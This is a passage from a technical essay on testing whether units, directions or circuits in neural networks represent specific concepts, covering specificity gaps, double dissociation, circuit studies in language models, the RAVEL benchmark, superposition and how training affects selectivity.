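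Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch that reduced the lead by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. The lead can halve without changing the answer, for example when the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already given the usual argument for continuous scores, that three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The experiment with names used new names and sentences for the test.

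The two groups largely agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the layer's neurons changed the answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They object mainly to the word "illusion", because they see such directions as real facts about the network's geometry. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether a direction represents a concept in normal operation. The most useful safeguard is to copy the whole layer's activity as well. If that has no effect but copying one direction does, the effect depends on separating activity that normally occurs together.

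### Measuring a probe instead of the model

A sufficiency test also depends on which output the tester measures. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise the relation between two words from a language model's activations. The words might be antonyms, such as "happy" and "sad", or a word and a more general one, such as "dog" and "animal". They then took the learned features to which the probe gave the most weight (256 for Llama 3.1) and inserted them into the activations for unrelated pairs, such as "dog" and "table". In a separate test, they removed the features from the activations for related pairs.

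The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. The middle column gives the net share of unrelated pairs that the probe reclassified as having the inserted relation. The last column gives the share of related pairs that the probe no longer classified correctly after the removal.

| Relation of the second word to the first | Switched after insertion | Lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 66% | 24% |
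| Opposite meaning | 79% | 62% |
| More general | 69% | 35% |
| More specific | 75% | 41% |

Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of these effects. In GPT-2, inserting the selected features switched at most 9% of the pairs.

These large effects are on the probe's answers. Diera and Scherp say they did not measure the language model's own output and make no claim about the words it would predict. The size of the effects is also less surprising because increasing the inputs that a linear probe weights most heavily is bound to change its answers a lot. Random features mostly have smaller weights, which could explain why they did so little. The probe might also respond to information that the language model never uses.

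A simple readout of one part of a network can be a poor guide to how that part affects the network's behaviour. For two reward models and about 695 pairs of answers, Nadaf calculated how much each part appeared to contribute to the final score, and compared this with the effect of patching that part. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so the parts with the largest apparent contributions were not the ones whose patching had the largest effect.

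A test of the features for opposites would have to insert them while Llama 3.1 itself produces text. For example, the model could complete "A word related to hot is", and the features would pass if inserting them made "cold" more likely relative to "warm".

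## Checking that the effect is specific to the category

If removing a unit stops a network from recognising birds, the network may need that unit for every other category too, for example because it keeps its layer's activations within a range that later layers can use. A matched random control cannot rule this out, so the tester also has to measure how removing the unit affects other categories. It also helps to remove equally good candidate units for those other categories and measure the effect on bird recognition.

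### A table of effects

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose at least three categories, some of them near misses for one another, and write a rule for each.
2. Find a candidate unit for each category, using the same search method and the same number of examples.
3. Remove one candidate at a time, always with the same kind of replacement value, and measure the damage to every category on new inputs.
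4. Put the results in a table with a row for each removed unit and a column for each category.

The diagonal then shows the damage each unit does to its own category. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points of accuracy an image classifier loses.

| Unit removed | Birds | Boats | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird unit | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Boat unit | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Bus unit | 6 | 26 | 32 |

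The specificity gap summarises each column in one number:

gap = damage from the category's own unit − average damage from the other categories' units

The gap is 40 − (10 + 6)/2 = 32 points for birds, 30 − (4 + 26)/2 = 15 for boats, and 32 − (6 + 28)/2 = 15 for buses. A gap near zero means that removing the category's own unit harms performance on that category no more than removing another category's unit.

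The gap of 15 for boats is an average of two very different comparisons. The boat unit does 26 points more damage to boats than the bird unit does, but only 4 points more than the bus unit. Perhaps the boat and bus units both respond to something vehicles share, such as rows of windows. If the tester had left out buses, the gap for boats would have been 26 and the boat unit would have looked quite specific. The gap therefore depends on which categories are compared, so the full table is more informative than the gap alone.

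The gap compares numbers within a column, so the photographs stay the same and only the removed unit changes. The earlier experiments on class-by-class damage in image networks compared numbers within a row, and so compared categories that may not be equally easy to disrupt. Comparing within a column has a different weakness, because some units do more harm than others whatever the category. Suppose there are only two categories, and removing one unit lowers performance on both by 40 points while removing the other lowers it by 10 points on both. The gaps are 30 and −30, although neither unit is specific to either category.

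These two gaps average zero. If every number in the table is the sum of how much harm removing the unit does in general and how fragile the category is, the gaps average exactly zero for any number of categories. A clearly positive average is therefore better evidence of specificity than a large gap for one category.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have long faced the same problem. Davies's *Double Dissociation* traces their standard solution to a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if the same ability by touch survived, this single dissociation might mean only that the visual task was more vulnerable to such damage. He wanted a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who could no longer tell things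 apart by touch but still could by sight. The two opposite patterns together are called a double dissociation.

Tim Shallice, a neuropsychologist whom Davies discusses, gives an example of why a single dissociation is weak evidence. Rare words are harder to read than common ones, so if a patient can read only the common ones, nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for rare words. The same problem arises when researchers disrupt brain areas with magnetic pulses. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns that one of the two tasks being compared may just be less sensitive than the other.

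Artificial networks easily produce single dissociations. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on items that followed a rule and on irregular items with arbitrary answers, presenting some items 20 times as often as others. He then removed more and more connections at random. The network tended to lose items in the reverse of the order in which it had learned them, so rare and irregular items went first even though the damage did not target them. Similarly, removing a unit might abolish a classifier's recognition of a rare dog breed and leave "cat" intact only because recognition of the breed is easier to disrupt. A matched random control can reveal this if the tester measures its effect on both categories.

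Even two opposite dissociations may not be enough. The scores below are invented.

| Patient | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A, with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| B, with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

Even if patient A does better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B shows the reverse, both tasks could rely on the same system. Performance on Task I might hold up under mild damage and then collapse as damage increases, while performance on Task II declines steadily. Shallice calls such patterns resource artefacts. Ruling them out requires that patient A do better than patient B on Task I, and that patient B do better than patient A on Task II.

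This follows from a short proof, which *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives in general form. Suppose performance on both tasks depends on one resource, and more of it never makes performance worse. If A beats B on Task I, A must have more of the resource, but if B also beats A on Task II, B must have more. Both cannot be true, so a single resource cannot explain the results. In the table of effects, this stricter test compares numbers within columns, as the specificity gap does. With only two categories, it is the same as requiring a positive gap for both.

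A proper double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that each part serves only one task. Bullinaria describes a reading network that David Plaut and Shallice trained on 40 words. Cutting connections from the letter units mainly harmed the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to a group of units that cleaned up the representation of meaning mainly harmed the reading of concrete words. Both parts of the network contributed to reading both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Likewise, an image classifier's "bird" and "bus" units could both have positive gaps even if the classifier used both units for both labels.

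Small networks can also produce double dissociations by chance. In Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden neurons, one neuron's contribution to an output was often larger than the total of all contributions, because positive and negative contributions cancelled out. Losing such a neuron could change the answer to almost any item. This rarely happened with 100 hidden neurons. He found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew. A tester who finds a double dissociation on a handful of inputs should therefore repeat the test on new members of both categories.

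### Circuits in language models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied the same method to circuits instead of single units. They built a table of effects for six tasks in five language models. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and false", picking the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary (indirect object identification), finding an object's colour in a passage, and answering easy and hard science exam questions. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

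The researchers built two kinds of circuit. One consisted of whole components, meaning attention heads and entire layers of neurons, of which a model has between 234 and 1,188. The other consisted of individual neurons, of which there are between 229,376 and 350,208. To find the important parts, they paired each of 1,000 examples per task with a slightly altered version that had a different answer. Patching every part separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of each patch:

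estimated effect = change in the part's activation × sensitivity of the right answer's log-probability to that activation

They calculated the sensitivity with two methods. Integrated gradients averages it over five points between the original and the altered example. Relevance patching changes the rules for tracing sensitivity backwards through the network. For each example, the 10% of parts with the highest scores formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of every part that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples.

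The researchers then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. They repeated the experiment with averages instead of zeros. The table gives the specificity gaps in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over tasks and models. The "Coverage" column gives the typical share of an example's circuit that was also in the task's circuit.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Coverage | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
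|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific. Removing either the circuit for addition or the circuit for science questions harmed addition. For most tasks, removing the component circuit found by integrated gradients did much more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same types, so these circuits would have passed an ordinary test of necessity. The 5.4-point gap under relevance patching came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

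The circuits' composition explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including only 26 layers of neurons. A circuit with 10% of the components contains about 24, and under integrated gradients over 90% of those were layers of neurons. Removing the circuit for any task therefore removed most of the model's neurons, which would be unlikely to harm only that task. The Llama and Qwen circuits contained many more attention heads, but their gaps under integrated gradients were also close to zero.

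The researchers separated the components that two tasks shared from those found in only one task's circuit, but the unshared components were mostly no more specific to their task. The exception was addition, where removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, but the neurons in them made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, an example's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons, while a task's circuit contained 2,242 on average. Most of the neurons that scored highly on one addition problem did not do so on most others. Removing the small shared set still caused a lot of damage. It is therefore fair to say that the model's addition depends on these neurons, but not that they are its mechanism for addition.

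Despite the gap of nearly 30 points, removing one task's neuron circuit also harmed other tasks in the study's results for Gemma 2 2B. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated all of the model's original accuracy on addition, and between 55% and 72% of it on the colour task and the two sets of science questions. Removing another task's circuit eliminated between 26% and 31% of the original accuracy on these four tasks. The neuron circuits therefore fail the stricter standard of leaving other tasks nearly unchanged. The small groups of neurons that Han and colleagues removed from larger models came closer to meeting it.

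The gap also depends on circuit size. When Li and Subramani included the top 30% of neurons in each example's circuit instead of the top 10%, the average gap fell to 18.1 points with integrated gradients and 14.8 with relevance patching.

### Two tasks without a gap

Indirect object identification did not fit the pattern. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged, so there was no damage to test for specificity. The model may still depend on neurons that differ from one example to the next, as a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests. The researchers repeated the study with learned features and found 256 that were shared by at least half of the task's examples. Removing these left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which reduced its probability by a factor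 of at least 160,000.

Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, which is the same in every example, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A circuit made of the features that most examples share would then leave out the ones that select the name.

The logic task also showed almost no gap in Gemma 2 2B, but this was because accuracy had almost no room to fall. The answer is always "true" or "false", so guessing gives about 50%, and the intact model scored little better than that. A tester should check that the intact network performs well on every category before interpreting a small gap in the table.

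Learned features did not remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity. Their average gap was 28.3% of original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. They covered 17.3% of an example's circuit on average, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. Their main advantage was smaller circuits, with an average of 226 features per task instead of 2,242 neurons. Li and Subramani tested only one model, and none of their tasks required a long answer or several steps, so the results might differ for larger models or harder tasks.

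### Sharing may be useful

It is tempting to treat a lack of specificity as a failure, either of the network or of the method. Li and Subramani suggest that it may instead be good design. Training may favour general operations that many tasks can use, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and these could help a model cope with tasks it has never seen. (Another possible reason for sharing is superposition, since two tasks may depend on different concepts that overlap in the same part.)

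Some evidence comes from one of the Llama models, in which all six task circuits shared 14 layers of neurons and three attention heads. One of these heads directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. A researcher who had studied it only on addition might well have called it a digit head. It seems more likely that the head attends to whichever tokens the task depends on, although the researchers examined only 16 prompts per task and did not test that description by intervening on the head.

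### Leaving correct sentences unchanged

For some categories, the most important comparison is with inputs that fall just outside the category, rather than with other categories. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for learned features that detect ungrammatical sentences and lower the probability that a model gives them. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word. They tested GPT-2 small, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5 on pairs covering 13 types of grammatical rule.

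They scored each feature by how much more active it was on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones. Then they set the highest-scoring features in a layer to zero and measured how the log-probability of each sentence changed. If the features really detect violations, three things should happen:

- Ungrammatical sentences should become more likely, and more so than after the removal of random features.
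- Grammatical sentences should stay about as likely as before.
- The removal should favour ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

Six models and 13 types of rule gave 78 cases. The features passed the first test in at least one layer in 61 cases, the second in 19 and the third in 30. They passed all three in the same layer in only four cases, and the results were statistically significant in only one of those four, a case in GPT-2.

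An experiment on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows a typical failure. Removing 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while removing random features lowered it by 0.02. Removing the same 15 features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features apparently made sentences less likely whether or not they contained an error. Without the test on grammatical sentences, the first result would have looked like good evidence for a detector of agreement errors. Removing only the highest-scoring feature did not solve the problem, so it was not just a result of removing too many features at once.

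The third test's results are harder to interpret because the test is stricter than it sounds. To pass, the altered model had to give the ungrammatical sentences a higher average log-probability than the grammatical ones. For agreement between words such as "these" and "books", removing features from GPT-2 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by 0.05. The effect was clearly stronger on the ungrammatical sentences, but the result counted as a failure because the grammatical ones still had the higher log-probability. Comparing the two changes would have been a fairer test. The failures on the second test do not have this problem, and they are enough to cast doubt on most of the supposed detectors.

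Hardy and Padó acknowledge that their scoring method may have missed better features, the autoencoders may not have learned them, or the relevant activity may be spread over several layers. Their results are therefore evidence that the features they tested do not represent grammatical errors, but do not show that the models have no such representation.

### Changing one fact and keeping the others

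Tests of specificity can also insert activity instead of removing it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such tests, built from things that have several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. To test a claim that a direction represents a city's continent, the tester copies the direction's value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into runs on prompts about Paris. The model should then answer "Asia" when asked for the continent of Paris, but still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak.

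The benchmark's cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the inserted value. Its isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays correct. The overall score is the average of the two. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over five kinds of things, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates.

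| What the tester copied | New cities, people or words | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Learned features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions trained also to preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These averages are less impressive than they look, because even a patch that does nothing can score 50%. If the model answers every question correctly to begin with, such a patch has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 100%. A patch that changes every attribute perfectly also averages 50%. A result near 50% could therefore come from a useless patch, an indiscriminate one or something in between, so it is essential to look at the two scores separately.

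Training the directions to preserve other attributes reduced the side effects, which suggests that some of them came from the choice of direction. Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but they still could not separate its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. These pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that used labelled examples. For the country attribute, the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a direction that seems unspecific in an early layer may have a more specific counterpart in a later one.

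Later benchmarks have adopted the same test. *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to learned features, testing for example whether changing them can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. *MIB* uses countries, continents and languages, and reports that methods can generally separate them, although less well in Llama 3. Copying the whole representation fails completely on *MIB* because the scoring requires the other attributes to stay the same.

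The isolation score can penalise a unit that represents a city's country perfectly well, because the country determines the continent. If the model works out the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, and the score will count the second change against the unit. The rule for the category should therefore specify in advance which other answers ought to change. A change of language along with country is harder to classify, because many countries share a language and some have several.

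### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a perfectly specific effect may be weak evidence of what a unit does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, forced one at a time to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as failing to start if its first picture never appeared.

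Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 200 others stopped two. Another 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game when disabled. In a table of effects on these three games, each of the 186 would look perfectly specific, and a reader could easily call it a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The chip's transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and every game is a long sequence of these operations. None of the circuits is for a particular game. Perhaps *Donkey Kong* was the only one of the three games to use a certain operation while starting up. The transistors for that operation would then be necessary only for *Donkey Kong* among the three, but a fourth game that used the operation would also fail without them.

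An image classifier could mislead researchers in the same way. If the categories are zebras, boats and buses, a unit that detects stripes may have a large specificity gap for zebras. Adding tigers and striped shirts to the table would expose the mistake. The comparison categories should therefore include some that share parts, textures or colours with the category in question, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

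Jonas and Kording suggest using simpler behaviours. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game, the transistors whose loss disrupted that operation would have been much easier to interpret.

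## Why a concept spreads across many neurons

Removing one unit often reduces a network's performance on several categories, and often doesn't eliminate its performance on any of them. We would expect both results from a distributed code. Trained networks develop such codes for several reasons, which have different consequences for testing. Some conditions instead favor one neuron per concept.

### Counting the patterns

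A layer of n neurons that are each either on or off can label n categories if each category has its own neuron. It can label 2ⁿ categories if each one has its own pattern of on and off neurons, because every extra neuron doubles the number of patterns. With 20 neurons, that is about a million categories instead of 20.

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare the drawbacks of using every possible pattern with those of a localised code. If about half the neurons are on for any item, later neurons need input from the whole layer to identify it, and two items at once produce a blend that may be impossible to separate. A localised code is easy to read and can hold several items together, but what the network learns about one item does not carry over to similar ones. Foldiak and Endres favour a compromise called a sparse code, in which each item turns on a small share of the neurons.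 With five neurons on at a time, a layer of 100 can form 75,287,520 patterns.

If each of those patterns labelled a category, every neuron would be on for 5% of the categories, or about 3.8 million. A neuron in the pattern for "bird" would have perfect recall for birds but a precision close to zero.

A shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and several thousand neurons in a layer could give each class its own neuron. Neurons run short only if the network represents many more concepts than it has labels for. This is likely in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that they contain information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens.

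### Superposition

On-off patterns suit a layer that represents one item at a time, but a photograph usually contains several. In superposition, each concept has its own direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. A layer of n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, and these are good enough for many purposes. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

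The smallest interesting case is three concepts on two coordinates. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each coordinate by the matching entry of the concept's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only concept 2 is present, the total for concept 2 is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the total for concept 3 is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

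| Concepts present | Coordinates | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one concept is present. When two are present, each one's reading is halved, and when all three are present, the readings are the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are rarely active together and the network can tolerate some interference when they are.

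The alternative is to give concepts 1 and 2 a coordinate each and ignore concept 3. Suppose each concept is present in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others. Ignoring concept 3 causes an error whenever it is present, so the error rate is p. Superposition causes an error when at least two concepts are present, so its error rate is 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1%, ignoring concept 3 causes errors on 1% of inputs, and superposition causes errors on about 0.03%. If p is 50%, both error rates are 50%, so superposition has no advantage by this measure.

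Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks that they trained to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were nearly always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own coordinate and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing extra concepts helps only because the network replaces negative totals with zero, which removes much of the interference.

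This proves that superposition happens in small networks, but the evidence about large ones is less direct. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their results carry over, and the abstract of a more recent talk, *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, still calls superposition a hypothesis about why neurons in real models respond to unrelated things.

### Removing part of an overlapping code

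Suppose a tester treats each coordinate in the example as a candidate unit and sets it to zero. The table lists the readings for concepts 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Concept present | Nothing removed | Second coordinate at zero | First coordinate at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

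When the second coordinate is set to zero, an input of either concept 2 or concept 3 scores 0.25 for both concepts, so the network can no longer tell them apart. The coordinate is therefore necessary for both concepts, although it doesn't represent either one.

The first coordinate is more misleading. It is positive only for concept 1, and removing it eliminates concept 1 while leaving the answers for concepts 2 and 3 correct. Judged by accuracy, it looks like a localised unit that affects only concept 1. Only the continuous readings, which fall from 1 to 0.75 for concepts 2 and 3, show that those concepts also depend on it.

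Finding the right direction helps, but removing it still affects other concepts. If the tester removes the direction of concept 2, concept 2's reading falls to zero, and the readings of concepts 1 and 3 again fall to 0.75. With thousands of neurons and smaller overlaps, the side effects on any one concept would be much smaller.

The concepts that share a neuron may be unrelated. In the small networks, concepts that tended to occur together got directions at right angles where there was room, while concepts that never occurred together tended to get overlapping directions. If large networks do the same, a neuron for birds might also respond to something that rarely appears in photographs with birds, such as a computer keyboard. Testing only near misses, such as bats and aeroplanes, would not detect this, so the test set also needs a broad random sample.

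Another small network had to compute the absolute value of each concept's strength. Many of its neurons had one large weight, for a main concept, and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the main concept, and its weaker ones come from a mixture of concepts. This would explain why a unit like AlexNet's butterfly unit can look nearly perfect in its top 60 images and much worse in images that activate it less.

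### When concepts line up with neurons

Even if a layer has room for every concept, the concepts need not line up with its neurons. Suppose a purely linear layer with two neurons stores "bird" as (1, 0) and "boat" as (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the next layer's weights are rotated by the same amount, the output is identical for every input. Training rewards only the output, so it doesn't favor the version in which each neuron stands for one concept.

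Most layers of neurons also replace each negative activation with zero, so the two versions no longer work equally well. The first version passes through unchanged because it has no negative numbers. In the second, a boat becomes (0, 0.71), from which the next layer computes 0.5 for "bird" and 0.5 for "boat". An operation that treats each neuron separately therefore encourages concepts to align with neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons of such a layer a privileged basis. They stress that the operation only encourages alignment, and that superposition works against it.

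Both forces appeared in small networks with this operation in the hidden layer. When concepts were often active, many neurons each represented a single concept. As the concepts became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. A concept can also need more than one neuron even when it shares none of them with other concepts. In the absolute-value task, a network with three concepts and six neurons used two neurons per concept, one for positive values and one for negative, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

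Whether to test a single coordinate therefore depends on where it is in the network. A coordinate is a reasonable candidate inside a layer of neurons, where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. A language model's residual stream has no such operation, so there is no particular reason to expect one coordinate to represent anything, and directions are better candidates. The best evidence that concepts align with individual channels in a real image classifier is the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*, where random directions matched far fewer human concepts than the original channels did.

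A neuron that responds to several concepts is thus weak evidence of superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations, one of which is that the concepts are at right angles to each other but don't line up with neurons. The overlap can also start by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows that a network's random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several concepts, and that training can then strengthen the overlap even when there are plenty of neurons.

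### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit on any single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either of two ways:

- Into parts that vary independently. Latitude and longitude might split like this, so a location would be two separate features.
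- Into parts that are never active together. Breeds of dog might split like this, with one direction for each breed.

If the days of the week lie on a circle, their representation can't be split into separate one-dimensional features. If they are evenly spaced, neighboring days are 51.4 degrees apart, and their coordinates are as follows.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
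| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, and for two other pairs of days. The second separates all seven days but puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. With both coordinates, moving forward one day is always the same turn of 51.4 degrees, which makes it easy to work out which day comes four days after Friday.

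Engels and colleagues searched for such structures by grouping learned features that point in similar directions. They found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Their interventions on the day and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that the models use these circles for this kind of calendar arithmetic.

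They also reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early and late hours shifting a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the change in the model's output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the circle held seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much as a time of day did. Moving a day's activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for, say, a train. Moving them along a direction off the circle that tracked early and late hours changed the prediction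 by an hour or two.

That is fairly strong evidence against reading the gaps between days as times of day. Two dimensions are still needed, because the seven states are arranged in a circle. A tester can pick out "Tuesday" with one direction and a high enough threshold. The direction that points at Tuesday has a value of 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. No single direction is enough for "day of the week, in order", so the tester has to treat both dimensions together as one candidate.

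### How training changes selectivity

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, which should discourage the network from relying on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues argue that this works only up to a point, because a network can withstand dropout by copying information to just enough other neurons. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%, using either the correct labels or random ones that the network had to memorise. Removing a share of neurons no larger than the dropout share did little harm to either kind of network. Beyond that share, accuracy fell much faster in the networks that had memorised random labels.

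Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread across a batch of images. On CIFAR-10, networks with batch normalisation withstood the removal of many units much better than networks without it. The units in the normalised networks were less selective for single classes but carried more information about class overall, which suggests that each unit's information covered more classes.

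Dropout can also have the opposite effect on selectivity. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks to sort artificial patterns into ten categories. They counted a hidden neuron as a local code if its activations for one category did not overlap with its activations for any other.

| Dropout during training | Average number of local codes |
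|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 |
| 20% | 16.1 |
| 50% | 20.7 |
| 70% | 34.5 |
| 90% | 73.8 |

With ten categories, 74 local codes come to about seven per category. This fits the copying argument quite well, since either several localised copies of a category or a distributed code can protect a network from dropout. But dropout made little difference at the usual rates of 20% to 50%. Local codes were also a minority, usually under 10% of the hidden layer, and they became much rarer when each category had its own output neuron, as in an ordinary image classifier.

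These techniques change selectivity only as a side effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed it directly, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In an 18-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6% without the extra term. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and to about 25% at α = 5. In a network for CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 while accuracy fell by 2 points.

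The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to directions (combinations of units), where measuring single units would miss it. To check, the researchers searched for the most selective directions. These were more selective than single units, as expected, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced selectivity in most of the network rather than just moving it, although class information may still have been concentrated in a few directions near the output.

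Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good performance, meaning that networks can learn to do well without much of it and that adding more doesn't help. Their result doesn't show whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, depends on a particular selective unit it has already developed. Like the earlier removal experiments, theirs covered only selectivity for whole classes, so the penalty might not suppress units that detect features such as stripes.

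### Networks that develop localised units

Localised codes do emerge in some networks without any reward for selectivity. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden units to repeat made-up three-letter words, where some "letters" were pairs such as "ea". Some networks saw one word at a time, and others repeated lists of up to nine words in order from memory. The vocabulary had either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

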